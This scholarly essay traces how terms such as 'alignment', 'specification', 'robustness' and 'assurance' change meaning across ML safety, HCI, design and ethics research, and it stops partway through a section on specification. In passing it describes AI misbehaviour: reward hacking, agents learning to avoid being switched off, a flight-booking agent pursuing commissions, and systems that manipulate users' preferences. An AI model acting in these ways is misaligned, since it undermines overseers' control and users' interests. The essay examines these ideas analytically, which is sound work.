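# How AI Alignment Terms Change Meaning in Design and Ethics Research

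## The research communities and the words they share

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people intend. Alignment researchers rely on six words: alignment, specification, robustness, assurance, trust and control. Designers, ethicists, engineers and lawmakers use the same words, often with different meanings. "Alignment" can mean fitting a system to one user or to the values of a whole society. "Control" can mean steering AI systems in general or a particular set of guardrails for very capable ones. Both examples come from *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that recommends a standard taxonomy.

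ML safety, the research on making machine-learning systems behave as intended and avoid severe harm, took several of these words from older disciplines. Assurance came from safety engineering, where engineers have to justify the belief that an aircraft or a chemical plant is safe enough to operate. Control came from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves through feedback. Specialists in human factors, the study of people operating machines, were measuring operators' trust in automation well before ML safety researchers did. So when a designer or an ethicist gives one of these words a new sense, the sense that ML safety researchers regard as the original may itself be borrowed.

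### Five research communities

ML safety researchers, who mostly call their field AI safety, study how a learning system can do harm without any bug in its code. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether a machine far more intelligent than people might cause human extinction. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this concern into problems that researchers could study by experiment. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and grouped five research problems by cause. Two arise when designers choose the wrong objective, so that the system causes side effects or "hacks" its reward by scoring well in a way nobody wanted. One arises when the right objective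 takes too many resources to evaluate often. The last two, which concern behaviour during learning, are dangerous exploration and distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Evidence in this field is usually an experiment on the system itself, in a simulated environment or on a benchmark, and sometimes a mathematical proof. The most extreme outcome these researchers fear is a capable system that pursues the wrong goal and that people can no longer stop.

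Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field includes any research aimed at preventing harm from AI, but that safety researchers in practice work with a narrower concept. Chua, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* as a survey from the computer scientist's perspective, and they complain that much current research is too broad because it includes extinction risk, ethics and government policy.

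Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computer systems. It began with the quantitative methods of computer science and engineering, and its researchers later added theories from cognitive science and phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. HCI researchers test a design by watching people use it. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist whose books introduced many designers to psychology, told designers in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* (1999) to stop speculating and observe real people doing real activities. He cited a colleague's rule that three to five people are enough for most purposes. Norman was concerned with users who are confused by a design, but HCI researchers also worry about users who feel no confusion and rely on a system that is wrong. For example, experiments have found that explaining an AI model's reasons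 can increase over-reliance and make decisions worse, although developers of explainable AI had assumed that explanations would help people work with the model.

Design research overlaps with HCI, and many people work in both, but design research studies how designers frame problems and develop solutions. Its evidence includes case studies, recordings of designers at work, and prototypes, since building something often reveals that the problem was not the one in the brief. Design researchers worry about solving the wrong problem well. In *Design as Communication*, Norman gives the example of BMW's iDrive, a single knob and display for operating more than 700 functions of a car. He grants that its hierarchy of menus was logical and well thought out. But drivers think in separate activities, such as warming the car or changing the radio station, and remember where each control is, whereas the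 iDrive put everything in one place.

AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI, including fairness, accountability and who holds power. Its two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, both began in 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared papers from those conferences with a similar number from safety researchers, 3,555 in all. The ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI capabilities. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but they rarely address each other in print. Ethics researchers give weight to documented harms and to the accounts of the people who suffered them. They can therefore count a system that works as its makers intended as a failure if it wrongs people who had no say in it.

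Safety engineering is the oldest of the five communities. Its practitioners analyse hazards in aircraft, plants, vehicles and similar systems to prevent accidents, including those in which every component worked as designed. They rarely find all their requirements in one document. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists regulations, engineering requirements, operating procedures, incident reports, expert knowledge and unspoken human expectations as sources. It also lists safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

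*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) compares these standards of evidence through a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17. Respondents rated the usefulness of various methods against four AI risks. Some methods involved human participants, such as testing an intervention with users, and others did not, such as running an automated benchmark. For risks that were both serious and current, both groups rated the human methods higher, by an estimated 0.74 points among sociotechnical researchers, who study a technology together with the people and organisations around it, and about 0.42 points among technical researchers. The gap looked wider in the interviews, where one technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence is easier to manipulate than numbers, and a sociotechnical researcher insisted that ten people can teach you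 a great deal if you ask the right questions. The survey probably missed the researchers least interested in each other's methods, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the fields together.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

Three of the six words reached policy readers as a set, which was developed at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) began with two categories, specification and robustness. They built small simulated worlds in which a software agent learns by collecting a reward, R. Each world also has a performance function, R*, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want. If R and R* differ, the agent faces a specification problem, because it can earn full reward and still do the wrong thing. If R and R* are the same and the agent still behaves unsafely,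 for instance because its surroundings have changed since training, it has a robustness problem. Leike and colleagues tested two recent learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily.

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added assurance to specification and robustness in the first post on DeepMind's new safety blog. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced the blog on the forum LessWrong and quoted Ortega and Maini, who called the scheme a useful way to sort current and future work and expected their views to change. Organisers of a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, soon adopted the scheme. In ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing the system to withstand perturbations, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling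 what it does before and during operation.

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the difference between specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes one that is rewarded for collecting dirt. If it learns to puncture its own bag and pick up the same dirt forever, its designers have a specification problem. If it breaks a vase, an object its training never included, they have a robustness problem. Assurance concerns whether anyone can understand how it chooses its actions, and whether they can switch it off safely.

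Specification and robustness describe how the system behaves, while the third category, assurance, describes what people can find out about that behaviour and do about it. Adding assurance also changed the boundaries of the other two categories. Leike and colleagues had classed safe interruption, the problem of an agent that learns to avoid being switched off, as specification because the reward left out something the designers wanted. The ICLR organisers moved it to assurance. They put verification, which means proving that a system has some property, under robustness, where few safety engineers would look for it. They put fairness under specification, as a question of how to keep historical prejudice in the data from showing up in the system. An ethics researcher could accept that placement only by assuming that the designers' purpose was fair.

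CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, brought the scheme to policy readers in a series of briefs called *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The overview keeps the three words but adjusts their definitions. Robustness "guarantees" that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, specification is about matching behaviour to the designer's intentions, and assurance is about whether human operators can easily analyse and understand the system. CSET also warns there that nobody can yet give machine learning the kind of guarantee that control theory, the mathematics of regulating physical systems, helps provide for aircraft and cars. Its definition of robustness therefore states an aim that engineers do not know how to meet. A companion brief defines specification as conveying to a system exactly what its designers want it to do. That is fairly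 easy when the task is to pick out the traffic lights in a CAPTCHA, the picture test websites use to screen out bots, but hard when the intention has nuances that mathematical language captures badly.

Two features of CSET's definitions matter for how other fields later used the terms. First, the definitions always use the designer's intention as the standard, leaving out users and bystanders. Second, CSET leaves out operator training and the integration of AI systems into existing networks because it takes AI safety to be about technical solutions, though it considers both worthy of attention. An HCI researcher or a safety engineer would regard both as central.

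*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), regroup the words again. Both divide development into specifying what a system should do, designing it to meet the specification, and verifying that it does, and both credit this division to a classic safety engineering framework. Assurance now falls under verification. The 2025 text places monitoring and intervention under a separate heading, control, whereas the ICLR organisers had counted monitoring and interruption as assurance.

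### Cooperation without a shared meaning

Sociologists and historians of science have studied how groups work together when they understand the same thing differently. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, examined the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, which the amateur naturalist Annie Alexander founded in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, needed the labour of professors, university administrators, amateur collectors, patrons and hired field hands. Star and Griesemer found that these groups, which had little in common, cooperated without reaching consensus, partly because they shared what the paper calls boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs, yet stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. It is loosely structured in common use and more tightly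 structured within each group. California was one such object. Collectors mapped its trails and campsites and biologists mapped its ecological zones, but both used the same state border.

People who borrow the idea of boundary objects often forget that Grinnell also standardised methods. He gave collectors precise rules for gathering, preserving and describing specimens, so that biologists could use an amateur's work whatever the amateur thought it was for. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) recounts that Star later worried people were applying the term to any object open to more than one interpretation.

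The historian Peter Galison met a similar puzzle in twentieth-century physics. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers had separate journals and conferences, and often disagreed about what entities existed and how to demonstrate them. In *Trading Zone*, he drew his answer from anthropologists' studies of trade between unlike cultures. A trading zone is a setting where groups coordinate locally despite large differences in their wider beliefs. *Trading with the Enemy* gives the example of two people who exchange a salt shaker for a statuette. One may regard the statuette as a religious object and the other as a decoration, but they only have to agree that the exchange is acceptable. Groups that trade for long enough develop a contact language, which may grow from a limited jargon into a pidgin and finally into a creole rich enough for poetry.

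His best scientific example is a rule for synchronising clocks. If a signal takes time 2T to travel from clock A to clock B and back, and A sends a signal at noon, B sets its clock to noon plus T when the signal arrives. Henri Poincaré used this rule in physics and in philosophical essays on the nature of time, and French military geographers used it every day to make maps. They could share the procedure without first settling what simultaneity is.

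Neither account covers people who do not realise that they use a word differently. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, call a word a counterfeit boundary object when each group wrongly believes that the other reads it the same way. Their examples are words that AI governance has borrowed from psychology and organisational science, such as "trust". When Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats and declarations of love in 2023, the company said that long conversations were "confusing" the model and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that such language draws attention to remedies suited to a confused person and away from others, such as software that detects drifting output. They concede that limiting length makes sense under either description, and that they cannot show that different wording would have led to different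 decisions. The distinction is still useful, because people who do not know that they use a word differently have no reason to ask each other what it means.

### The precedent of "affordance"

HCI has one well-documented earlier case of a borrowed word, "affordance". James J. Gibson, a psychologist of perception, coined the noun in the 1960s and developed it into a full theory in the 1970s. *The Theory of Affordances* defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface that is level, flat, rigid, large enough and knee-high affords sitting. Knee height differs between children and adults, so the same ledge may be a seat for one and not for the other. An affordance in this sense does not depend on anyone noticing it. *Affordances* (McGrenere and Ho, 2000) gives the example of a hidden door in a panelled room, which affords passage to anybody who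 fits through it even though nothing visible reveals it.

Norman brought the word "affordance" to designers in 1988 in *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, where he applied it to the perceived as well as the actual properties of a thing. In an endnote, he said that affordances result from mental interpretation based on past knowledge, and admitted that many followers of Gibson would disagree. For Gibson, a door with no handle or plate affords opening as long as the person in front of it can push or pull it, whereas in the sense of Norman's book it affords opening only if something about it shows the person how.

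Norman's definition of "affordance" gave designers a badly needed word for the visible cues that suggest an action. McGrenere and Ho argue that it also merged two separate tasks, making an object useful and showing people how to use it. They reviewed 19 HCI papers that used the word, most of them from the field's main conference. Eight followed Gibson, six followed Norman, and five followed neither. One of those five used "affordance" for a joystick drawn on a screen, and another cited Gibson for a usage that matched neither definition. The sample is small and depended partly on which papers were available, so the proportions are rough. McGrenere and Ho add that few people in HCI knew the word came from Gibson, which puts many of its users in the position that Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe.

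Norman tried three times to clear up the confusion over "affordance." In 1999, after reading designers on a mailing list who talked of "putting an affordance" on a screen, he replied that he had meant *perceived* affordances and took the blame for leaving out the adjective. He argued that a user can already click on any pixel of a screen, so drawing a button only shows where a click will do something. A few years later, in *Design as Communication*, he accepted the designers' usage because they had no other word for what they were doing and languages grow by stretching words in this way. In 2008, in *Signifiers, not affordances*, he urged designers to forget affordances and provide signifiers instead. He defined a signifier as any perceptible cue that people can interpret, whether or not someone put it there on purpose. For example, a late passenger can infer from an empty railway platform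 that the train has gone.

Designers kept the old use of "affordance" after the new word appeared. Norman had started that use and had more authority over the word than anyone else in design, but he could not reverse it. In the 2013 edition of his book, quoted in taylor.town's *Affordances are Inconceivable*, he was still lamenting that designers used "affordance" in ways unrelated to the original. The same blog reports that designers say "logout affordance" when they mean a logout button. That is one writer's impression, but it is consistent with Norman's complaint.

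### Four questions to ask of a word

We can identify such a change in meaning by asking what has the property the word names, who sets the standard for it, what counts as evidence of it, and what failure people use the word to warn about. The answers can differ even when two dictionary definitions look alike, and for "affordance" all four differ.

The two groups differ most in the evidence they use. Psychologists in Gibson's tradition measure the surroundings relative to the body. McGrenere and Ho describe a study of stairs by one such psychologist, Warren, who divided the height of the riser, R, by the length of the climber's leg, L. He found that climbing takes the least energy at one value of R/L and becomes impossible on two legs at another, and that both values are the same for climbers of different heights. Norman could not use such measurements to learn whether a visitor can work out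 how to open a door, and would have to watch the visitor try.

| Question | "Affordance" in Gibson's psychology | "Affordance" in Norman's 1988 book |
|---|---|---|
| What is it a property of? | An animal and its surroundings, taken together | An object as a person perceives it |
| Who sets the standard? | Nobody; the size and strength of the body settle it | The user, whose knowledge and culture the designer has to anticipate |
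| What counts as evidence? | Measurements of the surroundings relative to the body | Observation of people using the object |
| What failure does it warn of? | Missing or misjudging what the surroundings offer, such as a fall at a steep edge | A confused user who needs a sign to operate a door |

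## How "alignment" came to include the user

In 2017 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, changed his name for his subject from "AI control" to "AI alignment". He used both terms to mean getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. Rob Bensinger and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had suggested the new term as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem", the question of how people can keep a very capable AI acting as they intend. Bostrom treated this as a principal-agent problem, like that of an employer who cannot watch a worker with different aims all day.

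ML safety researchers already used the word "alignment". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had used "value alignment" to mean fitting a machine's objective to the values of the human race. In 2014 researchers at MIRI called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. In both definitions, alignment is a property of the system, with no reference to a particular user.

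Christiano's definition depends on the word "try". Suppose an AI agent books the wrong flight because it misreads a timetable. It was trying to do what the customer wanted, so it is aligned in his sense, though not very capable. If it reads the timetable correctly but books whichever flight pays a commission, it is misaligned. The definition does not specify who the operator is. The company that trained the agent and the customer who typed the request could both qualify, and they may want different things.

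Yudkowsky used "alignment" more broadly, to mean all research on building advanced machine intelligence so that running it has good outcomes in the world. This included questions such as how fast an AI might gain capability. He thought "AI safety" was a poor name for this research because engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up. Christiano objected that, under this definition, almost anyone who expects their work to improve the results of AI could claim to be doing alignment, including AI ethicists and people who simply make systems more capable. He added that researchers who accept so broad a definition cannot complain when others stretch the word.

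Defenders of the broad sense replied that their sense came first and that Christiano's narrower use had caused the confusion. The record does not clearly favour either side. Yudkowsky's definition is at least as old as Christiano's switch, and around that time Christiano himself described alignment as building systems that robustly advance human interests. But MIRI's earlier uses, like Christiano's narrow sense, concerned a system's goals. Christiano later called the narrow sense "intent alignment". ML safety therefore had no single original meaning for designers and ethicists to depart from.

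Some researchers also used "alignment" to mean the whole effort to stop AI from destroying humanity. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher in that field, argues that this use obscures how an AI could be aligned without being safe. A company could align an AI perfectly with its own pursuit of profit and still harm everybody else. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has also argued for this distinction.

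### Training on human feedback

Until about 2020, most AI researchers ignored the alignment problem or thought it silly to speak of a program's intentions. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* credits their change of mind to GPT-3, the language model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it did not reliably follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" did better to type a list of fruit with their translations, beginning with "Strawberry -> Fraise" and ending with "apple" and a blank. GPT-3 would then usually produce "Pomme". It could already do the task but did not tend to do it when asked.

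Developers supplied that tendency mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Jessica Hullman (2024), a computer scientist writing on a statistics blog, describes how it works. Developers recruit annotators, often without any special experience, show them alternative answers from the model, and ask which is better by a loose criterion such as "most helpful" or "least harmful". A statistical model of choice then converts their selections into scores. In the simplest version, called the Bradley-Terry model, each answer has a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

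P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that annotators will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Developers train a second model to assign scores that fit the recorded choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

With this method, alignment became an everyday engineering task, and AI researchers began to use the word for getting language models to do what people want. Christiano had meant getting them to try. The difference matters when a model fails through ignorance. Christiano would say that training improves GPT's capability if it helps GPT understand instructions better, and its alignment if it makes GPT follow instructions it already understands. Many papers on language models count both as alignment.

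The evidence changed too. Researchers who worried about superintelligence had to argue about goals that no existing system had, whereas developers could now count how often annotators preferred the new model to the old one. The annotators stood in for the eventual users, so the definition of alignment now included users, though only by proxy. These counts didn't measure what happened to people who later relied on the model's answers.

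### Which behaviour, and who defines it

Researchers who collect human feedback have to decide what to ask annotators. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues that the word "alignment" has helped them avoid saying what they decided. The political theorist Ernesto Laclau called a term an empty signifier if it has no fixed meaning, so that groups with different demands can rally behind it. Few people would object to AI that is "aligned with human values", but papers rarely explain what that requires. Kirk and colleagues found that some papers aligned AI with people's standards, wants, motives, expectations, goals or norms of communication, while others took the word to mean avoiding suffering or extinction.

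Researchers have to resolve this vagueness when they write instructions for annotators. Somebody has to choose which behaviours count and how to measure them, and choosing which values to use also means choosing whose. Kirk and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state two choices. The first is whether a dataset has broad dimensions, such as overall quality, or specific ones, such as honesty. The second is whether its definitions are prescriptive, with guidelines setting one meaning, or descriptive, with each annotator free to interpret the words. They took the distinction between prescriptive and descriptive from earlier work on labelling hate speech, where a platform needs one definition to enforce its rules, while a sociologist studying perceptions of hate wants many.

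| | Prescriptive: the developer supplies one meaning | Descriptive: annotators supply their own |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad:** overall quality | Annotators pick the better summary, guided by a detailed account of what a good summary does | Visitors to a website pick the better of two chatbots' answers, with no criteria |
| **Specific:** named traits | Annotators judge safety by objectives that Google derived from its AI Principles | Annotators pick the more helpful or more harmless answer and decide what those words mean |

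The choice of definition determines how to interpret disagreement between annotators. If the developer sets one meaning, disagreement is an error to reduce through better training or a majority vote, but if annotators supply their own meanings, it may be what the researcher wants to measure. Kirk and colleagues found one paper on text summaries that took both positions on the same page. It described the evaluation of summaries as subjective, then discussed averaging away differences between annotators as noise.

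Leaving a word undefined does not make a dataset neutral. Kirk and colleagues point out that the people who answer for a descriptive dataset are often a small group of crowdworkers in the United States, whose views developers then build into products for the rest of the world. They argue that this is more dangerous than a written rule because nobody has stated whose views the dataset reflects. They praise one team at OpenAI for recording how researchers, labellers and the company each shaped the preferences in its model.

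It is less clear that "alignment" is an *empty* signifier. Russell, Yudkowsky and Christiano each gave it a definite meaning, but their meanings differed. Laclau's term "floating signifier", a word whose meaning shifts with its context, seems to fit the disputes within ML safety better. "Empty" fits best where a researcher directly asks annotators whether a text is aligned with human values without giving a definition. Kirk and colleagues found such cases and called them the broadest and most descriptive use they could imagine.

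Kirk and colleagues give developers a framework for saying who defined the desired behaviour, but explicitly take no position on who should define it. An ethics researcher could use the framework to show that a company consulted nobody outside the company, but would need a further argument about the rights of the people affected to show that this was wrong.

### The claim that HCI got there first

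HCI researchers had a different complaint, that ML researchers had renamed an old subject. Gilbert (2024) makes the case in less than a page in *HCC Is All You Need*. Gilbert writes that the high-level goal of alignment is to bring a complex technology into line with what people want it to do, and that human-centred computing, the wider field that contains HCI, has worked on that for more than 40 years. Its researchers have asked who "people" are, how to find out what they want, how stable those wants are, whether people can help with the design, and whether the result is good for them. Researchers who treat alignment as human-centred computing could use its theories and methods "instead of re-inventing them under new names". Gilbert adds that perhaps nobody needs the word "alignment".

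Gilbert teases computer scientists by restating the argument as an equation. It defines aligned systems as those that minimise a loss, L, summed over H, the space of everything people want, and classes them as a subset of human-centred computing. The equation treats H as given in advance, so it omits a question that Gilbert raises and researchers in human-centred computing have long asked, which is how stable people's wants are. A system may change those wants while people use it.

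Gilbert's claim covers only what the paper's subtitle calls the sensible kind of alignment, not the kind associated with speculation about artificial general intelligence. Much of the claim's plausibility comes from this exclusion. A reader who commented on Hullman's post raised the case of a powerful system that nobody fully understands, one part of which has a goal incompatible with human goals. The reader could not see how a better user interface would help if the system can manipulate people to reach that goal. Hullman answered that HCI is much more than interfaces, but agreed that it would not solve many of the specific problems that ML researchers classify as alignment.

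Hullman herself thinks HCI has a lot to offer alignment, though not what ML researchers think they need. She compares the HCI researcher to a statistician hired to analyse a scientist's large, messy dataset. The scientist hopes for a clever technique, but the statistician tells them that the question requires different data. Hullman expects psychophysics, the study of how people judge stimuli, to be more useful than HCI for narrower problems, such as how many answers an annotator can compare before making careless mistakes.

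She gives the example of designers making charts for global health experts who track disease outbreaks. The designers first thought they should display the numerical uncertainty in the data. After working with the experts, they learned that a larger uncertainty came from differences in data quality between places, which the experts knew about but no dataset recorded. A team that had asked the experts to rank several error bars would have collected valid preferences among designs that all missed this larger uncertainty.

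Hullman doubts that ML researchers will take up these methods, because collaboration across fields is slow and their own field moves fast. She thinks HCI researchers are responsible for learning enough machine learning to make concrete suggestions, and she had begun reading ML papers herself. Her account is an informed opinion, not a survey finding, but it explains how both fields could share a goal for years and still work separately.

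The charge that Kirk and colleagues bring against "alignment" can also be brought against HCI's own central term, "user-centred design". *User-Centered-Design as an Empty Signifier in the Context of Developing Digital Applications* (2025) applies Laclau's analysis to that term. In this analysis, a term may gain its force by absorbing contradictory demands, and it unites people without resolving those demands. If so, replacing "alignment" with "human-centred computing" would still leave open the question of whose wants count. HCI's advantage over ML safety would lie in its methods for studying users, which work under either name.

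### Alignment in two directions

Hua Shen, a computer scientist, and 20 colleagues proposed broadening "alignment" to "bidirectional alignment", in which aligning AI to humans and aligning humans to AI are two halves of the same task. They base the proposal on a systematic review of more than 400 papers from HCI, natural language processing, machine learning and related fields (Shen, Knearem et al., 2025, *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*).

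The reviewers began with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, mostly from leading conferences such as CHI in HCI and NeurIPS in machine learning. They kept the 2,136 whose titles or abstracts contained terms from a list that included "human", "alignment", "value" and "trust". They then used six questions to narrow these to 411 papers, including which human values researchers had tried to build into AI and how people understand and evaluate the result. Thirteen researchers, divided into an HCI team and a machine-learning team, marked passages that answered the questions, with two people reading each paper. After building a framework from these notes, they classified every paper again. The two coders agreed 78 per cent of the time, which is respectable but not adjusted for agreement by chance.

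The reviewers concentrated on language models and text, and excluded work on physical robots, autonomous vehicles, accessibility, and art and design. The review therefore shows how computing researchers write about people and language models, but covers design research in much less depth. The reviewers say that they covered mainly computing fields.

They found that HCI and ML researchers collect different signals from people and use them differently. ML researchers mostly collected ratings, rankings and written comments, and used them as training data before a model's release. HCI researchers seldom studied ratings and rankings. They analysed a wider range of signals, including sketches and a person's location, to understand behaviour, and usually collected them while someone was using the system. HCI researchers also studied interactive alignment, in which the user and the AI settle the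 task, the method and the result as they go. An ML researcher might therefore use a user's correction as a training example, while an HCI researcher might take it as a sign that the user had misunderstood the tool.

The first half of the framework, aligning AI to humans, covers familiar questions about which values to use, how people express them, and how developers build them into a model. The reviewers sorted the values using Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which groups human values into broad types such as openness to change and concern for others. They then added a type for the values people want in AI tools, with usability as one of its two main parts. Usability, which had been HCI's standard measure of a good design for decades, became a human value with which an AI can be aligned. The scheme also exposed gaps, since none of the papers examined loyalty or protection of the environment.

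The second half, aligning humans to AI, sounds more alarming than most of what it covers. It includes teaching people how AI works, explaining its outputs, helping users spot errors and bias, auditing systems after release, and studying how AI changes jobs and friendships. Many of these activities make people better at resisting a system. The review also places the regulation of AI here, as one way society reacts to the technology. Banning a product is in some sense adapting to AI, but few legislators would describe it as aligning themselves to AI.

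The argument for this second half is based on studies of people at work. One study the reviewers cite adds to the evidence that AI explanations can fail to help users. In another, writers who used an AI assistant changed how they wrote and thought about writing, which changed what they needed from the next assistant. Developers who measure preferences only once, before release, would miss both effects.

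Shen and her colleagues first circulated this work in 2024 as a literature review, and NeurIPS accepted it in 2025 as a position paper. Both versions use the same framework and reviewed papers, and both end with three challenges for future research, but their purposes differ. In the review, Shen and colleagues offered a definition to organise the literature. They now argue that the research community should define "alignment" explicitly and include both directions. They blame the lack of a shared definition for slow progress and weak collaboration between fields. The review supports their description of the gaps, such as the shortage of work on long-term use, but counting papers by topic cannot show that a missing definition caused them.

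Although the 2024 review set out to define terms, readers who also know the ML safety literature could easily confuse the name of its first challenge with an existing term. The review calls the first of its three challenges the "Specification Game", which means stating an AI's goals precisely enough to match human intentions. ML safety researchers use "specification gaming" for a system that satisfies its stated objective without achieving its intended purpose.

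HCI researchers took up the idea quickly. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a workshop at the 2026 CHI conference, describes two earlier events on bidirectional alignment. A workshop at ICLR in 2025 drew more than 100 submissions, and a session at CHI that year filled its room with over 100 people. The organisers were reporting on their own events, and attendance is better evidence of interest in the idea than of its worth. But the organising team for 2026 included staff of OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind, so the wider sense of "alignment" had reached people inside the companies that train the models.

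### Can a manipulated user count as aligned?

An obvious objection to bidirectional alignment is that, if people adapting to AI is part of alignment, a system could become better aligned by changing its users without changing its own behaviour. For example, a news app whose owner wants people to read more celebrity gossip could learn what its readers like, or it could gradually get them to like gossip. Either approach would bring the app and its readers into agreement.

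*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) shows that older definitions have the same weakness. A definition of alignment as satisfying the preferences people express cannot distinguish a system that respects its users from one that gains their agreement "by shaping what humans come to want". The paper collects evidence that such influence is already common. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, for instance, changing which posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts. The one-directional sense of alignment is arguably more exposed to this objection, because it does not mention changes in the user and so gives nobody a reason to look for them.

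A ban on all influence would not work, because people form many of their preferences while using things. Schools, friends and good books also change what people want. Kanwal and Tran discuss an attempt by Carroll and colleagues to find a neutral rule for AI systems whose actions alter a person's preferences. The rule allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to hold. Almost no policy except doing nothing meets this standard, so the rule would usually recommend that the system do nothing.

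Limiting the *amount* of change is a more practical idea. *Co-Alignment* (2025) tested a method in which an AI and its partner adapt to each other, with a cap on how much behaviour may shift. The cap uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The paper reports that mutual adaptation raised robustness in unfamiliar conditions by 23 per cent. However, the human partners were simulated, so the experiment could not show how a person would respond to such influence. The cap also treats all change alike, so a student who learns a great deal from an AI tutor may exceed it, while a small nudge towards an overpriced loan may stay well within it.

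Kanwal and Tran instead try to say which changes are acceptable. In their model the situation at time t includes the state of the world, x, the person's preferences, θ, and the person's beliefs, b. The AI's action and the design of the interaction together affect all three at the next step. The system may try to improve the person's well-being only within certain constraints. One of these, inner coherence, concerns conflict between layers of preference, such as a craving for distraction and a commitment to finish a degree. If D measures that conflict at each moment, the constraint is

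Σ γ^t D(θ_t, x_t, b_t) ≤ ε,

where ε is the total conflict allowed and γ, a number no greater than 1, can give less weight to conflict in the distant future. Another constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back with the preferences held at the end, should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.

A sufficiently thorough manipulator could satisfy both constraints. Someone whom a system has persuaded at every level, from passing wants to deepest values, has no inner conflict, and they will look back with approval because the system produced the preferences they use to judge the change. Recruits to a cult often describe their conversion this way. Kanwal and Tran also require that changes in a person's values be based on good information and protected against manipulation, and the argument depends heavily on those conditions.

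The condition about information suggests a workable answer to the original objection. A person's adaptation to an AI should count as alignment only when it reflects what the system can do. For example, two people might use the same translation app. One discovers that it handles menus well and idioms badly, and starts checking the idioms. The other likes its confident tone and stops checking anything. Both have adapted to the app, work smoothly with it and are satisfied, but only the first has come to understand it more accurately. A researcher can establish this by comparing how often each person relies on the app with how often it is right. Human factors researchers call a version of this standard calibrated trust. By this standard, a manipulated user who believes that a system is more reliable than it is, or that it serves the user when it serves an advertiser, is misaligned even if they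 feel content.

The answer is compatible with bidirectional alignment as its proponents describe it. The 2024 review says users should adjust their confidence to a model's capability and track record, and it treats scepticism as a skill to encourage. But the review lists this as one topic among many. If it were a condition on the whole second half of the framework, a deceived user could not, by definition, count as a success.

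This kind of alignment requires accurate beliefs, but they are not always enough. A lonely man may know exactly what a companion chatbot is and what it can do, yet come to prefer its company to his friends' because its makers designed it to keep him talking. The design has changed what he wants. A warehouse worker may understand perfectly how a scheduling program works, including that it often assigns back-to-back shifts, and rearrange her family life around it because she needs the job. An HCI researcher who measured only her understanding would record a successful adaptation, while an ethics researcher would ask why the worker had to adapt rather than the program.

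## How "specification" became a conversation about intent

Before a scheduling program can assign shifts, someone has to define a good schedule in a form the program can use. ML safety researchers call this "specification". CSET's definition treats it as a one-way message from designer to machine. HCI researchers now also use the word for an exchange in which a user and an AI work out what the user wants.

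The word "specification" is older than either use. Software engineers write a specification to state what a program must do, and testers compare the finished program with it. Statisticians speak of "model specification" when they choose which variables a model contains and how it combines them. The problem described by the ML safety sense, a gap between what people specify and what they want, is also familiar. Rob Alexander of the University of York pointed out on a system safety mailing list that this gap is not peculiar to machine learning, "or even to software". In his view, machine learning only provides new ways to produce it (Alexander, 2018, *AI and safety*).

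### Three kinds of specification

Ortega and Maini's 2018 post on the DeepMind safety blog called the two sides of this gap the "ideal" and "revealed" specifications. The design specification, which the designers write down, lies between them. Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021) explains all three with the example of a robot that has to move a mug.

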